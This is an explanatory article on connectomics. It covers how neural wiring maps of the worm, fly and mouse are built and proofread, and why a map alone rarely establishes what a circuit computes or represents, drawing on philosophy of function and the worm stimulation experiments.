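# Why it is hard to establish what a brain circuit computes, and to carry the answer over to AI

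## Neurons, circuits and connectomes

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and of the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. Neuroscientists also call it an anatomical map or a wiring diagram. They completed the first one, of a millimetre-long worm, in 1986, and now have maps of the whole fruit fly brain and of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Most of the people who make these maps want to work out what the neurons do, for example how they let a fly detect motion or a worm back away from a touch. A functional claim is a statement about what a neuron or a group of neurons does, computes or is for. Researchers can rarely establish one from a map alone, and much of the work is the modelling, recording and experiments that come after it.

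In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed a wiring diagram to explain how neurons in the visual cortex respond to what an animal sees. According to *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024), that diagram inspired convolutional networks, the design that later set off the deep-learning boom. Hubel and Wiesel had no map of the actual connections to check their hypothesis against, and tracing such circuits directly in a mammal remains very hard.

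### Neurons and synapses

A neuron has a cell body and a tree of thin branches. In the textbook picture, which fits mammals reasonably well but insects poorly, signals arrive on branches called dendrites and the cell combines them. Its output leaves along another branch, the axon, usually as brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) found incoming and outgoing synapses mixed together on most branches of a fly neuron, with the cell body off to one side.

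At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a substance called a neurotransmitter onto the receiving neuron. An excitatory synapse makes the receiver more active, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less active. The effect depends on both the transmitter and the receiver's chemistry, so the same transmitter can have different effects in different animals. Glutamate mostly excites in the mammalian cortex, but Dorkenwald and colleagues treat it as inhibitory in the fly. They also treat the transmitter GABA as inhibitory, and acetylcholine as excitatory. Neurons can also connect through electrical synapses, which are direct channels between cells, but the fly maps do not yet include these.

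### Circuits, cell types and tuning

A circuit is a set of connected neurons that researchers study together because they think it produces some response or behaviour. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes one of the simplest, which moves the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* away from a light touch. A map of the worm's wiring showed that touch-sensitive cells in the tail connect to the circuit for crawling forward, and those in the head connect to the circuit for crawling backward. When Martin Chalfie and John Sulston killed the suspected touch cells with a laser, the worm no longer responded to a stroke from an eyebrow hair.

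Larger circuits repeat the same parts many times. A cell type is a class of neurons with similar shape, connections and gene activity, which researchers treat as one kind of part. The fly's eye has about 800 facets. The light-sensing cells of each facet connect to a cell called L1, and each L1 connects to a cell called Mi1, so two short rules cover thousands of cells. Matsliah and colleagues sorted the roughly 38,500 neurons of one whole optic lobe, the part of the fly brain that handles vision, into 227 types. They began with types that human analysts had defined by shape. For each neuron, they then counted the synapses it exchanged with every type, grouped neurons with similar counts, and repeated the count with the revised groups. They assumed that neurons with similar connections share a function, which is reasonable but may not always be true.

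Anatomy does not show how a neuron responds, so researchers have to record from a living animal. A neuron's tuning is how its response varies with some feature of the stimulus, such as the direction in which a pattern moves. Its receptive field is the part of the visual scene in which a stimulus can change its activity. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) measured both in a mouse whose excitatory neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. They held the animal's head still over a treadmill and showed it film clips and artificial patterns, some of which moved in 16 directions in random order. If a neuron glowed most when the pattern drifted to the left, left was its preferred direction. They recorded about 76,000 neurons this way, then mapped the same piece of brain.

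### Making a connectome

The finest branches of a neuron are only about 50 nanometres wide, according to *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, too small for ordinary light microscopes to separate. Electron microscopes can separate them, but need very thin slices. Bae and colleagues cut their block of mouse cortex into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days. People worked shifts around the clock to stop the machine if it was about to lose several slices in a row, because axons are hard to follow across a gap. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to image the slices. Software stitched the pictures together and aligned each slice with its neighbours, correcting for cracks and folds.

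UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes another way to get the pictures. The team cut the male fly's nervous system into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each one, shaved off a very thin layer and scanned again.

The next step is tracing, which means following each neuron from picture to picture. The worm's mappers, in Sydney Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge, first tried using a computer, but it filled a room and had only 64 kilobytes of memory. So the technician Eileen Southgate, working with John White, used coloured pens to mark each neuron with the same number on every large paper print where it appeared. When two tracks turned out to belong to one cell, they had to drop one of the two numbers. According to Emmons, the project took 15 years.

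Neural networks now make the first pass at tracing neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the kind Google uses, the flood-filling network, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same object. Such programs can mistakenly split a branch from its neuron or fuse two neurons into one. In the mouse data, the software fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects.

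People therefore proofread the result, which takes most of the labour. Bae and colleagues counted more than a million corrections by September 2024. A single mouse axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one long axon can take a person two weeks. Proofreading the female fly's whole brain took about 33 person-years.

Other programs find the synapses and assign each one a sender and a receiver. When Bae and colleagues checked their program against 8,611 synapses marked by hand, 96% of its detections were real, and it had found 89% of the real synapses. For the male fly, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports 82% and 81% on the same two measures. The last step is to count the synapses from each neuron to every other neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections with fewer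 than five synapses in their analyses, because five false detections between the same two cells are unlikely if the errors are independent. For the optic lobe, a threshold of two proved suitable.

### A connectome as a table of numbers

A connectome can be written as a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each neuron. Here is an invented example with four neurons. Each entry describes the connection from the row's neuron to the column's neuron.

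| From ↓ / To → | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In row A, neuron A makes 20 synapses onto B and 10 onto C. Column D lists all of D's inputs, 30 synapses from B and 20 from C. A threshold of five synapses removes the connection from B to C, which has only 3. That leaves two routes for signals from A to D, one through B and one through C. Whether C is inhibitory has to come from a separate prediction of its transmitter. If it is, A both excites D through B and inhibits it through C.

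The real connection matrix for the female fly brain has about 139,000 rows and as many columns, and The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* points out that most entries are zero. Dorkenwald and colleagues count 2.7 million connections of five or more synapses, or roughly one in 7,000 of the possible pairs.

### The simplest network model

To get from a table of counts to a prediction about activity, a modeller needs a rule for what each neuron does with its input. The simplest one in common use is:

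activity of a neuron = f(baseline + sum of [weight × activity] over all its inputs)

The weight of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by the strength of one synapse, with a minus sign if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The baseline represents the neuron's excitability, or how readily it responds. The function f is nonlinear, so the output is not proportional to the sum. A common choice of f sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, since a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. Fuller versions add a time constant for each neuron, which sets how quickly its activity approaches the value given by the rule.

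Suppose every synapse between the four neurons above has a strength of 0.05, all baselines are zero, and A fires 10 spikes per second. B then fires at 20 × 0.05 × 10 = 10 spikes per second, and C at 10 × 0.05 × 10 = 5. Input from B adds 30 × 0.05 × 10 = 15 to D's rate and input from C subtracts 20 × 0.05 × 5 = 5, so D fires at 10.

The synapse counts came from the map, but the strength of 0.05 was a guess. Fitting a model means adjusting its unknown numbers, called parameters, until the output matches some target. If an experimenter recorded D and found that it fires at 4, the modeller could raise the strength of C's synapses to 0.11, and the model would give 15 − 11 = 4. Lowering the strength of B's synapses to 0.03 would also give 9 − 5 = 4, so this one recording isn't enough to tell which synapses had the wrong strength. In a model of thousands of neurons, a computer adjusts the parameters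 a little at a time, always in the direction that reduces the mismatch. Modellers can also fit the network to perform a task, such as detecting motion in a film, and compare it with recordings afterwards.

Some analyses skip the fitting and the nonlinearity. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which maps a female fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord), sets each weight to the share of the receiver's synapses that come from a given sender. In the small example, B would have a weight of 0.6 on D and C a weight of 0.4. The method then calculates how strongly each of the other neurons ends up responding to a steady signal fed into one neuron. It is quick enough to score about 24 billion pairs. But the scores have no sign, so they cannot show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, and the paper says they are no substitute for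 experiments.

### The main maps

| Map | Published | Contents | Human labour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses | 15 years for the project | Emmons |
| Female fly, brain (FlyWire) | October 2024 | 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses between them | 33 person-years of proofreading | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Mouse, cubic millimetre of visual cortex (MICrONS) | April 2025 | over 200,000 cells of all kinds, 524 million detected synapses | proofreading continues | Bae and colleagues |
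| Female fly, brain and nerve cord (BANC) | June 2026 | about 156,000 neurons | 38.6 person-years of proofreading | *Distributed control circuits* |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,691 neurons, about 125 million synapses between them | 44 person-years of proofreading | Berg and colleagues |

The synapse figures were not all counted in the same way. The fly totals exclude any synapse that the mappers could not attach to an identified neuron at both ends, whereas the mouse total includes everything the software detected as a synapse. The mouse map is also less finished than the fly maps. Bae and colleagues had proofread the axons of only 1,433 neurons, to varying degrees. The mouse map is unusual because it combines wiring with recorded activity from the same animal. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was useless to ask for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre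 of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons.

### Seung and Movshon, 2012

Researchers were already arguing in public about whether such maps would be worth the effort before most of them existed. On 2 April 2012, Sebastian Seung of MIT and Anthony Movshon of New York University debated at Columbia University whether the brain's wiring makes us who we are (Radiolab, *The Great Brain Mapping Debate*, 2012).

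According to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, Seung argued that neuroscientists each study a small part of the system because they need to win the next grant and publish the next paper. He thought that perception, memory and disorders such as schizophrenia depend on how neurons connect across the whole system, so the way to understand them was to trace all the connections. A complete map might let researchers see the physical trace of a memory or the faulty wiring behind an illness.

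One of Movshon's objections was that a connectome shows every contact in one individual, when he wanted the coarser patterns of wiring and activity that different brains share. Memory might also depend on molecular switches inside neurons and synapses, which a wiring diagram would miss. The main objection was that even with every connection mapped, nobody knew how to work out what the connections compute. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012) reports Movshon's comparison with computers: "Studying the hardware doesn't tell you anything about the software."

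Seung answered that the brain is not an electronic computer. Movshon's own description of the brain as a special-purpose machine rather than a general-purpose one gives that reply some support. A desktop computer can run any program on the same chips, but a special-purpose machine should have much more of its program in its wiring.

The hardest exchange was about the worm, whose connectome was by then 26 years old and had not explained the whole animal. Seung suggested that the worm was a special case because its neurons are so difficult to record from. Carl Zimmer, one of the moderators, replied that if Seung's hypothesis were right, this difficulty shouldn't matter. That is a good objection to the idea that wiring is enough to reveal function, but a much weaker one to the more modest idea that wiring shows experimenters where to look. Chalfie and Sulston found their candidate touch cells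 in the anatomy, then needed the laser to test whether they were right.

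## What a claim about a circuit's function says

Chalfie and Sulston's worms stopped reacting to a light touch after a laser destroyed their touch cells. This suggests that the function of those cells is to detect touch, which could mean that they help produce the worm's reaction, that they evolved because they helped produce it, or that they perform a particular operation on their inputs. The experiment is good evidence that the cells help produce the reaction, but it doesn't show why they evolved or what operation they perform.

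### Three meanings of "function"

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Carl Craver developed the idea in 2001 for mechanisms, in which a part's role depends on how it fits together with the other parts. Researchers can establish this kind of function without knowing about an animal's ancestors, but they have to choose which capacity to explain. The heart's function is to pump blood if they are explaining circulation, but to make sounds if they are explaining how a doctor can examine it with a stethoscope.

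Hearts both pump and thump, but few people would say that they are for thumping. Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander held, roughly, that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part exists, which in biology usually means the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In this sense, a heart too diseased to pump still has pumping as its function, so it can be said to malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* notes that some theorists count only a trait's past effects, while others consider what it is disposed to do in the future. Allen and Bekoff, a philosopher and an ethologist, at first left the tension between Cummins's idea and the selection-based one unresolved, but later decided that biology has a use for both.

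"Function" can also mean a computation, a rule that pairs each input with an output. In this sense, addition is a function of a pocket calculator, whatever its owner uses it for.

The three meanings differ for a neuron in the locust's visual system, the lobula giant movement detector (LGMD). *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes how Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues studied it. As an object approaches the locust, the neuron's firing rate rises to a peak and then falls. The peak comes a fixed time after the object's image on the retina reaches a certain size, and it typically triggers the locust's escape.

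The neuron's contribution is to help start the escape. According to Gabbiani's team, its computation is to multiply two signals about the approaching object. Natural selection presumably favoured the neuron because it helped locusts get away from predators, but recordings of its activity cannot establish that. In a laboratory, the neuron may also help a locust jump away from a dark square on a screen. That is still a contribution, although nobody thinks the neuron evolved to make it. Another insect could use the same multiplication to time a landing, and a different calculation could tell another locust when to jump.

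Saying that a brain part evolved to compute something may also be problematic. Coelho Mollo points out in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* that a computation stays the same whatever material carries it out, whereas a function acquired through natural selection depends on the physical properties of the parts.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system like this. The first is the problem the system solves and why that problem matters. The second is the algorithm, which includes the steps from input to output and how the system represents information. The third is the implementation, or how physical parts carry out those steps.

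The locust's problem is to jump in time when objects of different sizes approach at different speeds. One solution is to jump when the image reaches a fixed angular size. To test whether locusts do this, researchers need to watch them respond to objects of many sizes approaching at many speeds. To argue that it is a good solution, they also need to know something about what attacks locusts in the wild.

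A simplified version of the proposed algorithm is:

firing rate = constant × ψ × e^(−αθ)

Here θ is the angular size of the image, ψ is how fast that size is growing, and α is a fixed number. The last factor shrinks as the image gets larger. For an object on a direct course at constant speed, ψ = (2/a) × sin²(θ/2), where a is half the object's width divided by its speed. The object's size and speed therefore affect only the factor 2/a, which scales the curve's height without changing the angle at which it peaks. That angle satisfies tan(θ/2) = 1/α. If α is 4, the peak comes at about 28 degrees, whatever the object's size and speed.

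If the neuron subtracted αθ from ψ instead, the angle of the peak would depend on the object's size and speed. Recordings can therefore distinguish the two algorithms, and Gabbiani's team found that additive combinations did not fit the firing rates.

The implementation uses the fact that adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. The branches that receive excitatory input compress it roughly logarithmically, the cell combines the result with the inhibitory input, and the zone where spikes begin applies a roughly exponential function. Researchers had to take measurements inside the cell to establish this. A connectome could show which neurons contact the excitatory and inhibitory branches, but not the logarithmic compression. Fresco and colleagues say that investigating this one neuron has taken more than 20 years.

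### One device, two computations

Even complete data on inputs and outputs may not settle what a device computes. Fresco and colleagues give the example of an electronic gate with two inputs. Here, "low" means 0.2 to 0.7 volts and "high" means 1.0 to 1.5 volts.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
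| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the fourth column the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which makes the device an AND gate. In the last column the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate. More measurements won't help us choose between these descriptions, because both fit every voltage the gate could produce.

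Some devices avoid this problem because they follow the same rule under either labelling. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is one example. Such cases are rare among larger devices. Of all the possible rules with five binary inputs and one binary output, only one in 65,536 stays the same when the labels are swapped.

With suitable labels, almost any physical system can be described as computing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the sun. If its successive temperatures are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to switch back and forth like a simple circuit. Many philosophers rule this out by requiring that a computing system would also have behaved correctly if it had started in a different state. The rock fails this requirement because what it does next depends on the sun. The gate meets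 it under both labellings, so the requirement doesn't remove the gate's ambiguity.

The same ambiguity arises inside the locust's neuron. Incoming signals add together where its branches meet. If those signals are logarithms of other quantities, the same process multiplies those quantities. Fresco and colleagues argue that researchers should look at what happens just before and just after this step. Here, a logarithm comes before it and an exponential after it, which supports interpreting the step as multiplication. They add that another circuit might still use the addition, and that the ambiguity can arise again for the larger system.

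In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir thinks the answer depends on what the signals represent. One can adapt his example by connecting the gate in the table to touch sensors on the left and right of a robot's gripping surface. In one robot, high voltage stands for pressure, so the gate's output signals pressure only when both sensors detect it, and AND explains when the arm moves. In another robot, low voltage stands for pressure, so the same gate signals pressure when either sensor detects it, and OR explains when the arm moves.

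Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that the surroundings matter but tries to explain what a gate computes without appealing to representation. He holds that the gate's causal connections to nearby parts are enough. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) replies that these connections do not always settle the matter. Suppose a device has low, medium and high outputs, which produce no movement, a small movement and a large movement of an arm. The device may compute AND if we group medium with low, and OR if we group medium with high. Looking at the arm doesn't help, because we can group its movements in the same two ways.

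Nir Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf therefore appeal to the environment. For example, if a small movement is as useless to an animal as none at all, that is a reason to group medium with low. Curtis-Trudel accepts that a device computes one thing only relative to a particular labelling, but argues that this is enough for scientific explanation.

An experimenter has to state the labels but does not have to choose between these philosophers. "This neuron multiplies" leaves out which quantities the neuron multiplies and which features of its activity stand for them. The evidence for these labels usually comes from outside the neuron.

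### What it takes to show that a neuron represents something

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron represents a face, a place or a direction of motion. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) sort the evidence offered for such claims. The simplest evidence is a correlation between the neuron's activity and the feature, but this can mislead. In their example, the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, so a neuron that responds only to colour will seem to respond to ripeness. Testing it on ripe green apples would expose the mistake.

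Decoding goes further. Researchers train a program to work out the stimulus from recorded activity, then test it on recordings it has not seen. Pohl and colleagues connect this to two ratios:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

H(s) is the uncertainty about the stimulus, H(r) is the uncertainty about the neural response, and I(s; r) is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose an animal sees faces and houses equally often, and a neuron fires at four equally common rates, two only for faces and two only for houses. Its rate always reveals the category, so its sensitivity is 1. Something other than the category determines which of the two rates for that category occurs, so its specificity is only 0.5.

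Accurate decoding shows that the information is present, but *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that saying the brain uses it is an additional claim. Information about a stimulus can only stay the same or shrink as signals pass from one stage to the next. If a program can detect faces from activity deep in the visual system, the information must already have been in the eye. Later areas may put it in a form that is easier to use, for example by responding to a face in the same way wherever it appears. So a decoder's success may show how good it is at extracting information, and reveal little about what the next neuron does with that information.

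Evidence of use has to connect the neuron's activity to later neurons or to behaviour. A correlation with the animal's choices is not quite enough, because the stimulus could drive both the neuron and the choice by separate routes. Changing the neuron's activity while keeping the stimulus the same gives better evidence. For instance, stimulating neurons that preferred one direction of motion made monkeys more likely to report seeing motion in that direction.

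It is less clear that researchers have this standard in mind when they use the word. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. The participants read short descriptions of brain activity in people looking at pictures of things such as faces and houses, and rated how much they agreed with six ways of describing that activity. Nearly all thought cognition involves representations. Yet when the neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether particular activity represented a face, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the face, processed it or carried information about it.

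Telling participants that the brain area belonged to a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether they said the area represented faces. Neuroscientists and psychologists were also unwilling to say that a face area misrepresented a house when the area responded to the house. Most philosophers who study the subject think that a representation must be capable of error. On this view, smoke doesn't represent fire, because it carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it.

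Favela and Machery suggest that the concept of representation is imprecise and may need to be reformed or even eliminated. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, objects that a concept can have a legitimate role in science without neatly sorting brain activity into representations and everything else. The undecided answers may also have been sensible, because the descriptions mostly reported correlations, and a diagram of a network is weak evidence that other neurons use a particular signal. Still, the survey shows that a reader can't assume "represents" means "carries information that later neurons use" unless the researchers say so.

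### Explanation and prediction

A researcher could avoid many of these disputes by asking only for accurate predictions. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, propose to redefine understanding in roughly this way. They suggest three tests of whether someone understands a circuit:

- simulating its activity under varied conditions
- predicting what happens when neurons fall silent, connections break or synapses change strength
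- generating artificial connectomes that are statistically, and perhaps functionally, indistinguishable from real ones

Their main argument is that evolution produces circuits through a long series of accidents, some ingenious and some clumsy, so a model simple enough for a person to follow may not exist. An accurate simulation could still let researchers test treatments or compare hypotheses on a computer. It is also easier to prove wrong than a verbal explanation, which can be satisfying even when it is false, because researchers can check the firing rates the simulation predicts. And it would get around Movshon's complaint that nobody knew how to work out what a complete set of connections computes.

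The locust example shows what such a simulation might leave out. The formula for the locust's neuron has very few adjustable numbers, covers sizes and speeds that nobody has tested, and explains why the peak stays at one angle. A large network fitted to the same recordings might match them equally well, but unless its users could follow how it worked, they would have less idea when to trust it on an unfamiliar stimulus. They would understand neither the brain circuit nor the model, though the model would be much easier to experiment on.

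Jain and Lichtman's second test brings the two aims closer together. A model that correctly predicted the effect of silencing any neuron would capture a good deal about causes, and researchers could run thousands of simulated experiments on it to look for a simpler account. Whether they found one would probably depend on the circuit. But even a perfect simulation would not show which of a circuit's effects natural selection had favoured.

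### Five claims about one neuron

The locust's neuron can illustrate how much more some claims require than others.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| It **responds to** approaching objects. | It fires in the same way whether or not an object approaches. |
| It **carries information about** the object's angular size. | With brightness, speed and other features controlled, its firing reveals nothing about angular size. |
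| It **represents** angular size for the circuit that starts the escape. | Its firing carries no such information, or changing that firing while the scene stays the same has no effect on the later neurons. |
| It **computes** the product of one signal based on the image's growth and another based on its size. | Its firing across many sizes and speeds does not follow the product. |
| It **is for** escaping predators. | Its effect on escape made no difference to the survival or reproduction of the locust's ancestors, and selection kept it for some other reason, such as avoiding collisions with other locusts. |

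One of these claims can be true without another being true. For example, a neuron could multiply two signals without any other neuron using the result. The last claim is the hardest to test, since nobody can record from the locust's ancestors. Researchers might compare related species that face different predators, or measure whether locusts with a weaker response get eaten more often, though that measurement would only show what the neuron does for locusts now.

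## What an anatomical map records, omits and gets wrong

A connectome supplies some of what a modeller needs to simulate a circuit, allows an estimate of other quantities and leaves the rest out.

| What a model needs | What the map offers | How researchers fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses between neurons | a count, with errors | proofreading, thresholds |
| Sign of each connection | an estimate | predicting transmitters from images, gene activity |
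| Strength of each synapse | an estimate from number or size | fitting, stimulating neurons |
| Electrical synapses | included for the worm, missing for the fly | sharper images |
| Neuropeptides and other neuromodulators | almost nothing | gene activity, experiments on mutants |
| Excitability and timing | almost nothing | electrical recordings, fitting |
| Changes through learning | one moment in the animal's life | recordings over time |
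| Differences between animals | usually one animal | more maps |

### Signs

Experts can often tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones in electron microscope images of mammalian brains, but not of insect brains. So Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to predict the transmitter. They started with fly cell types whose transmitters other laboratories had already identified by genetic or chemical methods. They found these cells in the electron microscope images and cut out a cube 640 nanometres wide around each synapse. The network learned to assign each cube to one of six transmitters.

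The network identified the correct transmitter for 87% of synapses in neurons it had not been trained on. Assigning each neuron the transmitter predicted for most of its synapses raised the accuracy to 94%. But a majority vote doesn't help when the network makes the same mistake across a whole cell type. It labelled Kenyon cells, which flies need to learn about smells, as using dopamine, when they use acetylcholine. It also recognised only 33% of the cell types known to use serotonin.

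Even a correctly identified transmitter may not show whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Eckstein and colleagues describe a circuit that seems to steer the fly away from unpleasant smells. They suspect that one neuron in it uses glutamate to excite one cell and inhibit another. If so, a model that treats each neuron as either excitatory or inhibitory would get one of those connections wrong.

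Some neurons may also release more than one transmitter. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* examined gene activity in 7,102 neurons from fly larvae and found 612 with markers for both GABA and glutamate, and 361 with markers for both GABA and acetylcholine. These markers show that a cell has the machinery for both transmitters, which is weaker evidence than observing the cell release both.

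### Strengths

Modellers usually assume that a connection with twice as many synapses is twice as strong, which seems to be a reasonable approximation in flies. Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022), in *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, found that the number of synapses between two neurons in a fly larva accurately predicts their total area of contact, which correlates with connection strength. In part of the adult fly's smell circuit, *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* attributes systematic differences in connection strength largely to the number of synapses.

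The position of a synapse could matter too, since a signal may weaken as it travels along a branch. In *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers in Drosophila* (2024), Moreno-Sanchez, Vasserman and colleagues simulated fly neurons that respond to approaching objects, taking the neurons' shapes from a connectome and fitting their electrical properties to recordings. The shape of the branches evened out the effects of individual synapses, so simply counting synapses loses little information in these cells.

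Counting synapses is a less reliable guide to connection strength in the rat cortex. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes recordings by Henry Markram and his colleagues from pairs of connected neurons. Response size varied 20-fold between pairs and correlated only weakly with the number of synapses. Their simulations suggested that most of the variation came from differences in how likely synapses were to release their transmitter when a spike arrived.

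One way to measure connection strengths in a living animal is to stimulate neurons at random and record how the others respond. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome as a starting estimate of which neurons affect which, so that experimenters need far less data. The method worked in simulations based on the fly's wiring.

### Electrical synapses, excitability, learning and individuality

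Dorkenwald and colleagues need sharper images before they can add electrical synapses to the fly map. The worm's connectome already includes them.

Excitability and timing have to come from recordings. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates the neurons that control a worm's crawling, using wiring from the connectome. Its physiological parameters come from whole-brain recordings and from voltage clamps, which hold a cell at a chosen voltage and measure the current through it. The simulated neurons switch between the activity patterns for forward and backward crawling seemingly at random, much as the real ones do.

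Recording every neuron may be unnecessary if the connectome is known. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the connectome and recordings from a few neurons can be enough to predict the activity of the others much better than chance. Without the connectome, the predictions failed. The number of recorded neurons required depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the size of the network.

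A connectome also shows an animal's wiring at one moment. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that a worm can learn something within a minute-long trial, so even measured connection strengths may mislead if researchers average them over many trials.

Wiring also differs between animals of the same species. *Neural Interactome* cites evidence that more than 75% of the worm's connections recur from one animal to another, while *Symmetries and synchronization from whole-neural activity in C. elegans connectome* cites differences of 25% to about 50%. In the fly, strong connections are mostly the same in the two maps that Dorkenwald and colleagues discuss. The Kenyon cells are an exception, and some of their wiring looks almost random.

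### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The worm is well suited to testing how much these gaps matter, because researchers can compare its wiring with the effects of stimulating almost any neuron in its head. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons switched on in response to light and glowed more brightly when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron for up to half a second, and watched the others for 30 seconds before stimulating the next. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

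A pair of neurons counted as "functionally connected" if stimulating the first reliably changed the activity of the second, and as "functionally non-connected" if it reliably had no effect. Many pairs met neither standard. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, counted as functionally connected, and in some of those the signal may have passed through other neurons.

Neurons in direct contact were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of the pairs in direct contact were not functionally connected.

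That comparison leaves out indirect routes, which might cancel or add to the direct one. So Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, with connection strengths based on synapse counts, signs based on gene activity, and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the simulation did worse than a model that predicted the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor.

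Signalling outside synapses was part of the explanation. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and of some other neuromodulators. In these worms, a smaller share of neuron pairs were functionally connected, and the wiring predicted responses somewhat better.

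The neuron RID gave the clearest example. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and the shortest wired routes to them rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

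A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and functionally non-connected in the mutants. Signals between these neurons were about as fast as those between other pairs. Researchers had mostly studied neuropeptides as a slow influence on how excitable neurons are, but in these pairs they seem to transmit signals as an ordinary synapse does.

These worms were somewhat abnormal. Before the experimenters immobilised them, the worms crawled at an average of 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Peptides may also work unusually quickly in such a small animal, since they don't have far to drift.

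### The peptide map

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the peptide signals that could pass between the worm's neurons. An earlier screen had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor outside the animal and found 461 in which the peptide activated the receptor. The map uses only the combinations that worked at low concentrations, which came from 92 pairs of genes. It links one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes its receptor, and branches of both run through the same nerve bundle.

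The resulting network was much denser than the synaptic one, with 34% of all possible links compared with 2.5%. Only 5% of the pairs it linked also had a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but the peptide map links them to much of the nervous system.

This map shows what could happen, but not when a neuron releases a peptide, how much it releases or how the receiving cell responds. Randi and colleagues found a reliable response in only 6% of the pairs they tested. Many of the 34% may therefore be inactive in an immobilised worm, or act too slowly or weakly to show up within 30 seconds. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* reports that there is still no robust way to detect peptide signals in the fly.

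### A model that needed the real wiring

A later model from the same laboratory seemed to support the opposite conclusion. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, by Matthew Creamer and his colleagues, describes a network in which one neuron could directly influence another only if the connectome contained a synapse between them. The researchers fitted the strengths of these connections to recordings from the stimulation experiments, then stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the results with data from worms not used in the fitting.

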